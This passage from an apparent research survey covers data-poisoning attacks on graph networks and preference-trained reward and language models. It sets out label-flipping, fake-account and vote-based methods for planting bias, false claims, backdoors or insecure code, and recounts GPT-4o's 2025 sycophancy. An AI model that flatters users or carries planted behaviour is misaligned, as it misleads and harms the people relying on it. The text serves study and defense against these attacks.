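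A short calculation explains much of the gap. If every node has $d$ links, each step has weight $1/(d+1)$, ignoring the small effect of one new link on the normalization. Linking the victim to a node $w$ of another class adds $w$ to the victim's two-round total with weight $2/(d+1)^2$, because $w$'s message can stay in place for one round at either $w$ or the victim. The link also adds each of $w$'s $d$ neighbours with weight $1/(d+1)^2$. Linking one of the victim's neighbours to $w$ adds only $w$, with weight $1/(d+1)^2$. If $w$'s neighbours share its class, the direct link has $d+2$ times the effect, or six times when each node has four links.

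In a preference graph, a fake account can link only to answers, not to other users, so its effect on honest users' embeddings resembles the indirect attack. But it affects answers' embeddings directly, so an attacker who wants to promote a stored answer can alter one of the two embeddings that determine its score.

### Treating the graph as a parameter

Nettack aims at one node. Metattack, which Zügner and Günnemann (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Graph Neural Networks via Meta Learning*, proposed a year later, tries to lower accuracy across the whole graph. It handles the two-level problem by recording the training of a substitute network and differentiating through every step. With learning rate α, training updates the weights by

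$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t-\alpha\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A)$$

so the final weights $\theta_T$ depend on the matrix of links $A$. The chain rule gives the effect of $A$ on the loss $L$ that the attacker wants to raise:

$$\frac{dL}{dA}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial A}+\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_T}\,\frac{d\theta_T}{dA},\qquad \frac{d\theta_{t+1}}{dA}=\frac{d\theta_t}{dA}-\alpha\,\frac{d}{dA}\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}}(\theta_t;A)$$

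The first term is the direct effect of a link on message passing, and the second is its effect on the trained weights. The attacker does not know the true classes of the unlabelled nodes, so the strongest version of Metattack computes $L$ from the substitute's own predictions on the clean graph. It scores every pair of nodes by

$$S(u,v)=(1-2a_{uv})\,\frac{dL}{da_{uv}}$$

where $a_{uv}$ is 1 if the two nodes share a link and 0 if they do not. The factor in brackets reverses the sign for existing links, which the attacker can only delete. Metattack makes the permitted change with the highest score, retrains the substitute for 100 steps and repeats until it has spent the budget. These are the resulting accuracies for a GCN trained on the poisoned graph:

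| Links changed | Cora-ML | Citeseer | PolBlogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4% | 71.5% | 93.6% |
| 1% | 83.0% | 70.8% | 88.6% |
| 5% | 75.5% | 65.4% | 77.5% |
| 10% | 65.5% | 61.4% | 73.9% |

Changing 1% of the links had almost no effect on the citation graphs, even though the attacker could add or delete links anywhere.

Zügner and Günnemann also trained a classifier on Citeseer that used only the papers' words, not their citations. On the clean graph, it was less accurate than the GCN and a second graph model, Column Networks, but it was more accurate than both after Metattack changed 5% of the links (about 188). Its accuracy must therefore have been between 67.8%, which Column Networks scored after the attack, and 71.5%, which the GCN scored on the clean graph. Using the citations had made the GCN at most 3.7 percentage points more accurate than the word-only classifier, and the attack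 lowered the GCN's accuracy by 6.1 points.

The comparison suggests a general condition. Let $G$ be the accuracy that pooling adds without an attack, $D_{\text{pool}}$ the accuracy that the attack takes from the pooled model, and $D_{\text{alt}}$ what it takes from the alternative. Pooling remains worthwhile only if

$$G>D_{\text{pool}}-D_{\text{alt}}$$

On Citeseer, $D_{\text{alt}}$ was zero because false citations cannot affect a classifier that never uses citations. In a preference graph, the links are the labels, so false links also corrupt a single reward trained for everyone. Only a separate model for each user would avoid this. A fair test therefore has to train both CoPL and the single reward on the same poisoned labels. CoPL's advantage over the single reward was 2.0 points with two groups of users and 6.4 with four. Once an attack lowers CoPL's score by that much more than the single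 reward's, the operator would do better without personalization.

To locate the damage, Zügner and Günnemann mixed weights and graphs from clean and poisoned versions of Cora-ML, this time with 25% of the links changed. Weights trained on the clean graph were right 85% of the time on that graph and 83% on the poisoned one. Those trained on the poisoned graph were right only about 52% of the time on the clean graph. Nearly all the damage was in the weights, which every node shares, so an operator who discovers fake accounts after training would have to retrain the model as well as delete the accounts' links. In CoPL, the shared parts are the message-passing matrices and the learned starting embeddings of the answers.

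About 81% of Metattack's changes on Cora-ML were new links, mostly between papers on different subjects. That pattern explains only part of the damage. At a 5% budget, Metattack lowered accuracy to 75.5%. A random method that was given every paper's true subject, and that added links only between subjects and deleted them only within subjects, lowered it to 82.0%. Zügner and Günnemann leave open what else makes Metattack's chosen links so harmful.

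### Adding fake nodes

An attacker who only opens accounts cannot make most of Metattack's changes. Fang, Wen and colleagues (2022) note in *GANI* that an attacker on a social network can hardly alter other people's relationships or profiles, but can create new nodes and connect them to existing ones, which researchers call node injection.

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes a version that poisons the training data. Their program repeatedly picks a fake node, then a second node to link it to, then a false class for the fake node. It receives a reward of 1 if the accuracy of the attacker's substitute network falls and −1 otherwise. On average, the fake nodes have as many links as real ones. The table gives the accuracy of a GCN trained on the poisoned graph.

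| Dataset | No fake nodes | 1%, random links | 1%, optimized | 10%, optimized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora-ML | 85.4% | 84.0% | 79.0% | 69.8% |
| Citeseer | 77.3% | 75.8% | 70.1% | 62.0% |
| PubMed | 85.6% | 84.9% | 82.4% | 69.0% |

The fake nodes' share of the training labels was much larger than their share of the nodes, because only a tenth of the real nodes had labels for training, while every fake node had one. On Cora-ML, the 28 fake nodes in the 1% test supplied about 9% of the training labels, and the 281 in the 10% test supplied half. In a preference survey every honest user gives labels, so 1% of the accounts would normally supply about 1% of them. Optimizing the false classes added little to the damage, since adding 1% fake nodes with random classes and optimized links still lowered accuracy on Cora-ML to 80.4%.

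The fake nodes were also easy to recognize. Sun and colleagues gave each one the graph's average features plus random noise. Fang and colleagues object that this noise can overwhelm the sparse word lists of real papers.

An attack with unlabelled fake nodes better isolates the effect of links. In *Scalable Attack on Graph Data by Injecting Vicious Nodes*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2020) used ten such nodes, with 20 links in total, against one victim. They simplified the neural network so that the victim's class scores were linear in a fake node's features and links. The sign of each gradient then gives the best choice without a long search. The best words for a fake node are those typical of the wrong class and rare in the right one.

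On Cora, the GCN's accuracy on the victims fell from 92.8% to 30.4%, whereas random fake nodes lowered it only to 86.8%. The average paper in Cora has only four links, so ten fake neighbours can easily outnumber the real ones. On a graph of about 150,000 Reddit posts, Wang and colleagues used half as many fake nodes as the victim had links and could not design the fake nodes' features. Accuracy still fell from 86.0% to 57.2%.

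The attack became much weaker when the fake nodes could not link directly to the victim, and also when they had random features. Both restrictions apply to a fake account that targets an honest user of CoPL, because CoPL allows no links between users and gives accounts no features to forge.

### Injection attacks since 2025

Recent work has mostly made fake nodes harder to notice or easier to inject. *JANUS* (Zhang, Pei and colleagues, 2025) generates fake nodes that match both the features of real nodes and the wider patterns of the graph. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to inject fake nodes when the attacker cannot inspect the model.

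*PEANUT* (2026) needs only access to node embeddings, not a substitute network or repeated optimization. It attacks networks already in use, so it is evasion rather than poisoning. It would still matter to an operator who adds new accounts to a preference graph and reruns message passing without retraining, because the new links would immediately change existing users' embeddings.

*Devil's Hand* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2025) presents a poisoning attack on graph learning with local privacy protection, in which each user adds random noise to their own features before sending them to the server. The server averages the noisy features over neighbours, which cancels some of the noise, and trains a graph network on the result. The attacker gives each victim one fake neighbour, which sends the most extreme values the privacy rules allow. The attacker also links the fake users to each other to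 keep the average number of links per user unchanged. The attacker doesn't need to know the victims' features, classes or neighbours.

By default, He and colleagues targeted 9% of the nodes, using fake users equal in number to 7.2% of the nodes. The GCN's accuracy on the targeted nodes fell from 84.2% to 66.1% on Cora and from 89.1% to 81.2% on a Facebook graph. The accuracy of GraphSAGE, another graph network, fell from 81.8% to 54.8% on the targeted nodes in a graph of users of the music service LastFM. Accuracy over the whole graph fell less.

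Stronger privacy made the attack more damaging. In one set of tests, the average loss was 3% at a privacy setting of ε = 1 and 8.4% at ε = 0.01, where smaller values mean more noise. With one of the noise mechanisms, this happens because stronger privacy widens the range of allowed reports. For a true value between −1 and 1, the range is −4.1 to 4.1 at ε = 1 and −400 to 400 at ε = 0.01. Honest reports at the stricter setting are spread almost evenly over that range, so a fake user who always sends an extreme value adds about three times the variance of an honest neighbour.

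A similar problem would arise if an operator protected preference labels by randomly reversing some and then correcting for the reversals. At ε = 1, an honest label stays unchanged with probability 0.73, and the correction multiplies the remaining signal by 2.16. A label from a fake account that skipped the randomization would therefore count as much as 2.16 honest labels.

The injection results are easier to compare as errors per fake node. For He and colleagues' results, this calculation assumes the published accuracy applies to all the victims, and it leaves out harm to other nodes.

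| Attack | Graph | Fake nodes | Extra errors | Errors per fake node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 1% | Cora-ML | 28 | 143 | 5.1 |
| Sun and colleagues, 10% | Cora-ML | 281 | 350 | 1.2 |
| He and colleagues | Cora | 195 | 44 | 0.2 |
| He and colleagues | Facebook | 1,618 | 160 | 0.1 |
| Wang and colleagues | Cora, one victim | 10 | 0.6 | 0.06 |

The highest figure comes from the attack in which fake nodes held a disproportionate share of the training labels. The attack that aimed ten nodes at a single victim has the lowest, but that would not matter to an attacker who is targeting only one person.

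### Why errors travel

When the weights are fixed, the number of rounds limits how far an error can spread. A GCN with two rounds bases each prediction only on nodes within two steps. CoPL's four rounds extend that reach to users who share no answers with a fake account. More rounds also mix in more honest data, so a longer reach need not mean more damage. He and colleagues varied the number of averaging steps from 0 to 16 and found that the attack reduced accuracy at every setting. Retraining removes the distance limit, because a false link anywhere can change the shared weights.

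Links between unlike nodes do harm because message passing works best when neighbours are alike. Fang and colleagues calculated that on average 87% to 91% of a paper's neighbours share its subject in four versions of the citation graphs, and their attack chooses links that reduce this share. In preference graphs, neighbours are less alike even before an attack. The two groups in CoPL's two-group test disagreed on about half of the pairs. If everyone labels according to their group, users from different groups who label the same pair still agree about half of the time, while users from the same group always agree.

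Of all pairs of users who label the same two answers, half are in the same group and agree, a quarter are in different groups and agree, and a quarter disagree. So only about two thirds of the users who share a preferred answer with someone are in that person's group. Rejections are more informative because, in this idealized case, users who disagree are always in different groups.

Nodes with few links are easier to mislead. Sun and colleagues deleted real links at random and found that their attack became more effective as the graph became sparser. In the CoPL survey, each answer has only about three labellers, close to the average of 3.6 links per paper in Citeseer, so one fake label can make up a quarter of an answer's links. Users have more links, but many of those lead to answers that a single account can distort.

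In a GCN, degree normalization gives a fake node with one link $\sqrt{6/2}$, or about 1.7, times the weight of an honest neighbour with five links. The same effect made splitting labels between accounts more effective for an attacker in CoPL. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks as An Influence Maximization Problem* (2021) relates the attacker's choice of nodes to the network theory problem of choosing a few people to start a message so that it reaches as many others as possible.

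### How far the results apply to preference graphs

None of these experiments combined two kinds of node, signed links and a ranking loss, so it is not known how much damage poisoning would do to a preference graph. These differences could make the damage larger or smaller than in the experiments.

| Property | Citation graph | CoPL's preference graph | Probable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features | Fixed words | Starting embeddings learned in training | Less honest evidence against false links, but nothing to forge |
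| Node types | Papers link to papers | Users link only to answers | Fake accounts are at least two steps from honest users |
| Links | One kind | Preferred and rejected | Each false label adds two links |
| Prediction | One class per node | Many comparisons per user | Small shifts reverse only close comparisons |
| Attacker's changes | In Metattack, any link | New links from the attacker's own accounts | Metattack's figures are probably too high |

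The evidence is inconsistent on how node features affect the damage. DeepWalk learns embeddings from links alone, so in this respect it is closer to CoPL than a GCN that uses word lists as features. When Metattack changed 5% of the links, classification accuracy with DeepWalk's embeddings fell from 94.7% to 41.0% on PolBlogs but did not fall on Citeseer. On Cora, the ten fake nodes of Wang and colleagues reduced DeepWalk's accuracy from 84.0% to 58.0%. This was a smaller loss than the GCN's, perhaps because they had designed the attack on a simplified GCN.

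Classification errors do not convert directly into wrong preferences either, because the number of reversed preferences depends on how many close comparisons each user faces. If false labels reduce a reward difference from 1 to 0.7, the predicted probability that the user prefers the higher-scoring answer falls from 0.73 to 0.67, and the user still gets the same answer. The same shift would reverse a comparison in which the difference began at 0.2. He and colleagues found that the attack also reduced accuracy in link prediction, in which the network predicts whether two nodes should share a link. That task is closer to predicting a preference than assigning a subject is.

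The hundred accounts in the booking-site example would add about 1% to the survey's links. Changes on that scale by Metattack lowered accuracy on the citation graphs by less than one percentage point, even though it could edit anyone's links, so a hundred accounts trying to make the whole model worse would probably achieve little. But accuracy on PolBlogs fell by five points, which is a reason for caution, and the attacks on single nodes show that a few links can do serious harm when they all affect the same prediction.

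## Poisoned feedback in reward models and language models

Experiments on ordinary reward models leave out the links between users, but they use the same kind of labels and the same Bradley-Terry loss as a personalized model. Whether many honest users protect a reward that everybody shares depends on how many of them have labelled the subject the attacker is targeting.

### Reversing a small share of the labels

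Wu and colleagues study an attacker who can reverse at most $B$ labels to promote or demote a target answer. The attacker has two ways of choosing which labels to reverse.

The gradient method, like those used against recommenders, estimates how far a small change in each label would raise the target's reward above the average. The attacker doesn't know the random weights the operator will start training from, so the method averages these estimates over several starting points. It then reverses the $B$ labels with the largest effect.

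The nearest-example method is much simpler. To promote a target, the attacker finds the $B$ pairs whose rejected answer is most similar to the target and reverses their labels, so the model learns to reward answers like it. Similarity can mean a short distance between embeddings or a small difference in reward. The method needs so little computation that a dishonest annotator could apply it roughly by eye, and it was the only one that Wu and colleagues could run on a large language model.

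The attacker had the hard task of promoting the answer that the clean model scored lowest in the dataset. Success is again the share of comparisons that the target answer wins or ties.

| Task | Labels reversed | Success of the best promotion attack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness of chatbot answers | 0.3% | 100% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 1% | 60% to 70% |
| Product reviews, neural network | 5% | 100% |
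| Product reviews, linear model | 10% | 100% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 5% | Over 60% |
| Simulated robot (Hopper) | 10% | About 90% |
| Simulated robots (Reacher and Walker) | 10% | Just over 50% |
| Atari games | 5% | Nearly 50% |

In the harmlessness task, the reward model was based on LLaMA-7B and the dataset had 30,000 pairs, so 0.3% is about 90 labels. Wu and colleagues ran this test only once because of its cost. They attribute the result to the data, which contains many identical answers to a limited set of prompts. This gave the attacker plenty of near-copies of the target. An assistant that writes a new answer to every question produces fewer near-copies, so an attack on its feedback would probably need a larger share of the labels.

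The damage carried over to a language model trained on the poisoned reward. For a randomly chosen target that the clean model gave less than 1% of the time, the success rate was 93% when 1% of labels were reversed and 99% when 5% were. Accuracy on held-out comparisons hardly changed in most tests.

These percentages differ from the share of labels that fake accounts hold. An attacker who bribes a real user replaces an honest label with a false one, while an attacker who opens a new account only adds a false label. Adding a false label changes the slope of the loss by the probability that the model gave to the honest choice, which is 0.5 when the model rates the two answers equally. Reversing a label also removes the honest label's contribution, so the total change is always 1. In the booking-site example, a tie takes 225 reversals, half the 450 false labels that new accounts would have to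 add.

The attacker in these tests could also pick the most useful labels anywhere in the dataset. In a survey with random assignment, someone who controls 1% of the accounts would hold, on average, about one of the 90 most useful labels. Poisoning is easier when few people label the data. Wu and colleagues point out that their harmlessness data came from roughly 330,000 question-answer pairs labelled by only 70 people, so four dishonest annotators could poison nearly 6% of it.

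### Defenses that did not hold

Wu and colleagues tried several defenses developed for other kinds of poisoning. Spectral outlier detection removes pairs whose embeddings look unusual. Another method trains a first model, discards the labels that fit it worst and trains again. ALIBI adds random noise to the labels and then corrects for it statistically. None had a significant effect in the harmlessness task, even with only 0.3% of labels reversed. On the other tasks, ALIBI worked best. On product reviews with 10% of labels reversed, it cut the success rate of promotion attacks from 100% to about 60% and that of demotion attacks to about 40%.

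The failures are understandable. The attacker reverses labels on ordinary pairs, so the pairs themselves do not look unusual. A false label also fits the first model well if that model was trained on many similar false labels.

Wu and colleagues recommend collecting labels from many annotators, each supplying a small fraction, and taking a majority vote on every pair. An attacker could satisfy the first condition with a hundred fake accounts that supply eight labels each. The majority vote would remove the disagreements that a personalized model learns from, unless the operator first grouped users with similar tastes. The attacker could then try to outvote the other users in one group.

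### Finding the cheapest set of labels

More recent attacks exploit the fact that a reversal always changes the slope by the same amount. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, studied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. They assumed a log-linear model, in which a weighted sum of fixed features determines how probable each answer is. Reversing label $i$ then shifts the slope of the total loss by a fixed vector $v_i$, which is proportional to the difference between the two answers' features. A similar result holds for reward models that are linear in fixed features. For training to end at the attacker's chosen weights, the set $F$ of reversed labels has to satisfy

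$$\sum_{i\in F} v_i=-g^\dagger$$

where $g^\dagger$ is the slope of the honest loss at those weights. The attack becomes a search for a few vectors that add up to a given total.

No fast method solves every such problem, so Yang and colleagues used approximations. The faster one picks the label whose vector lines up best with the remaining total, subtracts that vector and repeats. On 50 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, it recovered all seven labels reversed in a planted attack in about 0.14 milliseconds. The model retrained on the altered labels was about 19 times as far from the clean model as from the planted target. However, they had chosen a target that seven reversals would reach exactly, and a real attacker's target may not be exactly reachable. They also derive conditions under which no attack within a given budget can succeed.

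Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, start from an existing attack and look for a cheaper one with the same result. Suppose the reward is linear in $n$ features. Let $\phi_i$ be the difference between the features of the two answers in pair $i$, and let $\theta_i$ be the share of labellers who prefer the first. Training ends at the weights $r$ for which

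$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma(r^\top\phi_i)\,\phi_i=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\theta_i\,\phi_i$$

The right-hand side contains only $n$ numbers, however many pairs there are. Any two sets of labels that give the same $n$ totals therefore produce the same reward, and the attacker can use linear programming to find the set with the fewest reversals.

With a single feature, an attacker can reverse fewer labels by choosing pairs that differ more in that feature. Suppose the feature measures how promotional an answer is, and an attack reverses 40 labels on pairs that differ by 0.5, which shifts the feature's total by 20. Reversing 10 labels on pairs that differ by 2 has the same effect. Extra features make such substitutes harder to find. If those 10 pairs also differ in length, and length is a feature too, the attacker has to reverse more labels to cancel the change in the length total.

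Kusaka and colleagues applied their method to an attack that reverses 5% of the labels to make a language model write longer answers. They trained the models with DPO and measured how much longer the answers became.

| Dataset and model | Pairs per feature | Fewer reversals | Added length, original attack | Added length, cheaper attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-13b | 14 | 8% | 25% | 37% |
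| PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-2-7b | 18 | 11% | 29% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 24 | 13% | 44% | 40% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-13b | 31 | 20% | 163% | 127% |
| HH-RLHF, Llama-2-7b | 39 | 30% | 108% | 87% |
| HH-RLHF, Phi-3.5-mini | 52 | 30% | 55% | 27% |

The savings grew with the number of pairs per feature. They appeared in synthetic data at about five pairs per feature, but not in a real dataset with fewer pairs than features. Some of the savings came from a weaker attack. For Phi-3.5-mini on HH-RLHF, the attack used 30% fewer reversals but lost half its effect, so each reversal had less effect on average. The drops for the two Llama models on that dataset are within the margin of error.

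An operator can also use the fixed vectors. In *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), the defender removes the $K$ pairs with the longest $v_i$ before training, where $K$ is the largest number of reversals the defender expects. The length does not depend on which answer won, so reversing a label cannot hide a pair from this filter. The filter biases the model even when there is no attack, because it discards honest labels. It discards the pairs whose answers differ most, and in a personalized system those may reveal the most about a user's tastes.

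### What this could mean for a small shared basis

Kusaka and colleagues prove that, when features are fixed, adding more never lowers the minimum effort an attack requires. They did not study personalized models, so any conclusion about a shared basis is an inference. A model like LoRe scores every answer along a handful of directions. Once the operator has frozen these, they act as the features of any reward fitted to everyone's labels, such as a default for users who have not labelled anything. With six directions and the 80,000 honest labels of the earlier survey, such a default would have more than 13,000 labels per feature. The experiments stop at 52 labels per feature, but they suggest that this default would be comparatively easy to corrupt.

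Several things limit this conclusion. The attacker can produce only rewards that the frozen directions can express, so if none of them separates promotional answers from plain ones, no labels will make the default favor answers that promote the booking site. An established user's weights depend only on that user's labels, which the attacker does not control. The most efficient attack also requires the whole dataset and the freedom to reverse any label in it, while an attacker with a hundred accounts can choose only the labels those accounts give.

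The effect of an attack is harder to predict while the operator is still training the directions. Kusaka and colleagues also show that when the features themselves can change, the minimum cost can in the worst case fall to that of a model with one feature, though they regard this case as too pessimistic for practice. In LoRe, six directions of 4,096 numbers each contain 24,576 adjustable values, and having about three labels per value might leave an attacker little room. An operator who reduces the number of directions to learn more from ten labels should at least test whether this makes the shared reward easier to move.

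### Changing a language model through votes

Users of a public chatbot can vote on its replies, though they usually cannot edit its training data. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether one user with no special access could use votes to teach a model false claims. The attacker controls the prompts and the votes, but the model writes every reply.

The attack relies on randomness in a model's replies. The attacker writes prompts that make the model about equally likely to give a true or a false statement, then votes for the false one whenever it appears. The false reply has to appear sometimes for the attacker to vote for it, but if it always appeared, the votes would change the model little. The prompts also have to resemble the questions that other people will ask later, so that the change carries over. In the tests, two small models gave the false reply 47%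 and 68% of the time, and GPT-5 gave it 43% of the time.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the voting records instead of attacking a live service. They mixed 200 poisoned examples with 1,800 ordinary ones and trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, with KTO, a method that learns from separate upvotes and downvotes. They then had the model choose between a true and a false statement about an invented animal. It chose the false one 5% of the time before the attack and 51% afterwards, or 65% if the attacker's prompts had included the target question. Guessing would give 50%, so the weaker attack made the model choose the false statement about as often as chance, and only the stronger one made it choose that statement moderately more often.

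Invented financial news was easier to plant. With 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, the model chose the false headline 81% of the time. With 100 poisoned examples and 10,000 clean ones, it still did so 73% of the time, compared with 34% without poisoned examples. Scores on a short test of general knowledge stayed about the same.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. For the invented animal and the false news, Hillel and colleagues saw no lasting effect in datasets of up to 5,000 examples, even with 40% of them poisoned. In a preliminary test with 5,000 poisoned examples out of 10,000, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. An attack that succeeds this rarely even when half the feedback is poisoned is not a practical threat to a large service.

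The training method also mattered. With DPO and 200 poisoned examples in 2,000, Hillel and colleagues report rates of 11% in multiple choice and 5% in open answers. They describe this as comparable to KTO, but KTO produced 51% to 65% in the same task. They therefore offer only weak evidence that all methods of learning from preferences share this vulnerability.

The exception was insecure code. After training on 2,000 examples, 200 of them poisoned, the model left out a standard security check in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that the model could already write the code both ways, so the votes only had to change which way it tended to write it. Getting a model to promote a booking site would probably be more like the code task than the invented-animal task, because a language model can already write both promotional and plain travel answers.

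Preventing users from writing the replies seems to give substantial protection. When the researchers put the false answers directly into the training data, the same share of poisoned examples led to false answers to 93% of open questions. An operator who lets users edit a reply and then trains on the edited version would lose that protection.

### Whether honest users dilute an attack

Attackers may be no less dangerous on a large service, even though each has a smaller share of the feedback. The strongest evidence for this comes from Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text, and found that the number of malicious documents needed to plant a backdoor stayed nearly the same. As few as 250 were enough, according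 to *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), which adds that the 2025 International AI Safety Report treated the result as undermining the idea that larger datasets dilute poison. Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning. Hillel and colleagues also concluded that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share.

Theory gives some support to the opposite view. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds labelled pairs to force a model to follow a complete target policy. When training penalizes drift from a starting model, as is usual for language models, and each example is a single reply, the number of pairs needed is at most about

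$$\frac{\lambda\lVert\omega\rVert^2+2\bar n\lVert\omega\rVert}{0.28}$$

where $\bar n$ is the number of honest labels, $\omega$ holds the target reward's weights and λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights. This grows in proportion to the honest data, but it is an upper limit. With $\lVert\omega\rVert=1$ it allows about seven false pairs for every honest one, far more than any of the experiments needed. Nika and colleagues also prove a lower limit for DPO, but it stops being informative when the honest dataset is large. Their results are compatible with dilution but do not prove that it protects anyone.

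A result by Yang and colleagues is more useful here because it gives a lower bound on the number of labels the attacker has to reverse. The attacker needs at least $\lVert g^\dagger\rVert/(2\beta)$ reversals, where β is a constant of the training method and the vector $g^\dagger$ is a sum over the honest labels. If the dataset doubles and the mix of labels stays the same, $g^\dagger$ roughly doubles, and so does the bound. But labels on subjects that the attack leaves alone add almost nothing to $g^\dagger$, since the model's predictions for them do not change.

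The disagreement largely disappears once the honest labels are counted by subject. If $m$ honest labels bear on the attacker's comparison and a share $p$ of them oppose the attacker, then new accounts need

$$(2p-1)\,m$$

false labels to reach a tie. With 1,500 labels and $p=0.65$, this is 450. If the service grows tenfold and so does the number of labels about booking sites, the attacker needs 4,500. If all of the growth is in questions about recipes and homework, 450 is still enough.

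Ordinary text almost never contains a backdoor's trigger, so $m$ is close to zero at any scale. The clean examples in *LLM Hypnosis* were general-purpose feedback, and probably few of them contradicted the false headlines. Hillel and colleagues also suggest this explanation, describing the clean feedback as mostly unrelated to the attack. Neither experiment tested an attack on a subject that thousands of honest users were also voting on.

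Honest users therefore protect one another on common subjects but offer little protection on rare ones. To estimate how many false labels the system can withstand, an operator should count the honest labels for each kind of comparison, not just the total. The formula leaves out the language model's existing knowledge. That knowledge seems to be why the invented animal rarely appeared in open answers. It helps against false facts but is unlikely to help much against attacks on matters of taste.

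### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Pooled feedback can also harm users even when every vote is honest. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt late on April 27 and the next day began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

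OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that a model update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes and changed how the model used memory and recent data. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, and OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI presents this as an early assessment and does not say how much of the increase in flattery came from the votes.

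OpenAI released the new version after offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up votes and on which replies people preferred. Such measures cannot reveal a fault that users reward. An operator would have the same problem if it judged a poisoned model by feedback from the accounts that had poisoned it.

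*gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, who went further and called any use of thumbs-up data risky. A personalized model would lose a lot without this data, because votes in everyday use are one of the few ways to learn about people who never take surveys. The episode supports the more limited precaution of capping how far votes can outweigh other signals. Searching for fake accounts would not have helped, because the voters were real people giving their opinions.

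### Containing the damage or concentrating it

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI promised more personalization through features that would give users more control over how ChatGPT behaves. If the reward had differed between users, people who dislike flattery might have escaped the change. But those who vote for agreeable replies would have received even more of them, and these users may include the people most harmed by such replies. OpenAI noted that a user's stored memory sometimes made the flattery worse, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increased it.

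A calculation shows how personalization changes a deliberate attack. Suppose the 1,500 honest labels about the booking site come equally from four groups, and 65% of the labels in each group favour the plain answer. Suppose also that the attacker's accounts imitate one group perfectly. When the model fits a group's reward, it gives that group's labels a weight of 1 and other groups' labels a weight between 0 and 1.

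| Weight of other groups' labels | False labels needed for a tie in the target group | Resulting support for the plain answer in other groups |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no sharing) | 113 | 65% |
| 0.5 | 282 | 57% |
| 1 (one reward for everyone) | 450 | 50% |

Less sharing between groups reduces the harm to groups outside the target. It also means the attacker needs fewer false labels to sway the target group, because fewer honest outsiders outvote them. With no sharing, the attacker needs the same number of labels per affected user as before, but no longer needs labels for users who would never book a trip. If the attacker directs all 800 labels at one isolated group, support for the plain answer there falls to 21%, compared with 42% in a single shared reward.

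Small groups are the most vulnerable. A group of 100 people out of the 10,000 would supply about 15 of the 1,500 labels, and five false ones would be enough for a tie. The attacker would need additional labels to make the accounts resemble the group, and the model would have to be able to recognize so small a group. A shared-basis model in which personal differences hardly matter, as on Community Alignment, would behave much as in the last row of the table.

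Poisoning can cause damage that is largely confined to one group. In *Poison Once, Refuse Forever*, Al Mamun, Alouani and Abu-Ghazaleh (2025) used written training examples instead of votes to make language models refuse about 90% of harmless requests concerning a chosen group, but only about 2% of unrelated ones.

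## Testing a personalized reward model for damage to other users

Researchers have discussed the possibility, but as of December 2026 no published experiment appears to have poisoned a graph-based personalized reward model and measured the harm to other users. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) describes a method for expanding a few human labels into a large training set, and warns that someone could fill the original labels with preferences for toxic or misleading answers. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), by contrast, suggests that a model of how people differ could stop attackers from exploiting average behaviour. An operator has to test a particular model to learn which effect is stronger, but can build most of the test from methods in existing studies.

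### The nearest experiments

Ferdinan and Kocoń, in *Personalized Models Resistant to Malicious Attacks for Human-centered Trusted AI* (2023), came closest to such a test. They trained models to predict how each of 82 annotators would judge the sentiment of Reddit posts. Malicious annotators marked a post as negative if it contained any of 15 common words, such as "religion" or "government". Ferdinan and Kocoń then scored the models only on their predictions for genuine annotators.

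In the first experiment, half of the annotators were malicious and falsified up to half of their labels. The share of variation in genuine labels that the model explained fell from 24.9% to 13.6% when it ignored annotators' identities, but only from 28.2% to 26.7% when it received them. In the second experiment, malicious annotators falsified every label on posts containing chosen words. Personalization made no significant difference until malicious annotators made up 40% of all annotators.

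The results suggest that personalization can contain an attack, but the conditions were easy for the defense. The malicious annotators did not try to resemble anyone, so a model could learn to associate the false labels with their identities. An attacker who copies a group's tastes is trying to prevent that association. The smallest attack in the second experiment also used 10% of the annotators, far more than the 1% in the booking-site example. The models had no preference graph and did not learn from pairwise labels.

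*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) uses pairwise labels, some from adversarial annotators, and learns how much to trust each annotator. But it fits a single reward for all users, so it can't show whether an attack on users with one set of preferences also affects users with another.

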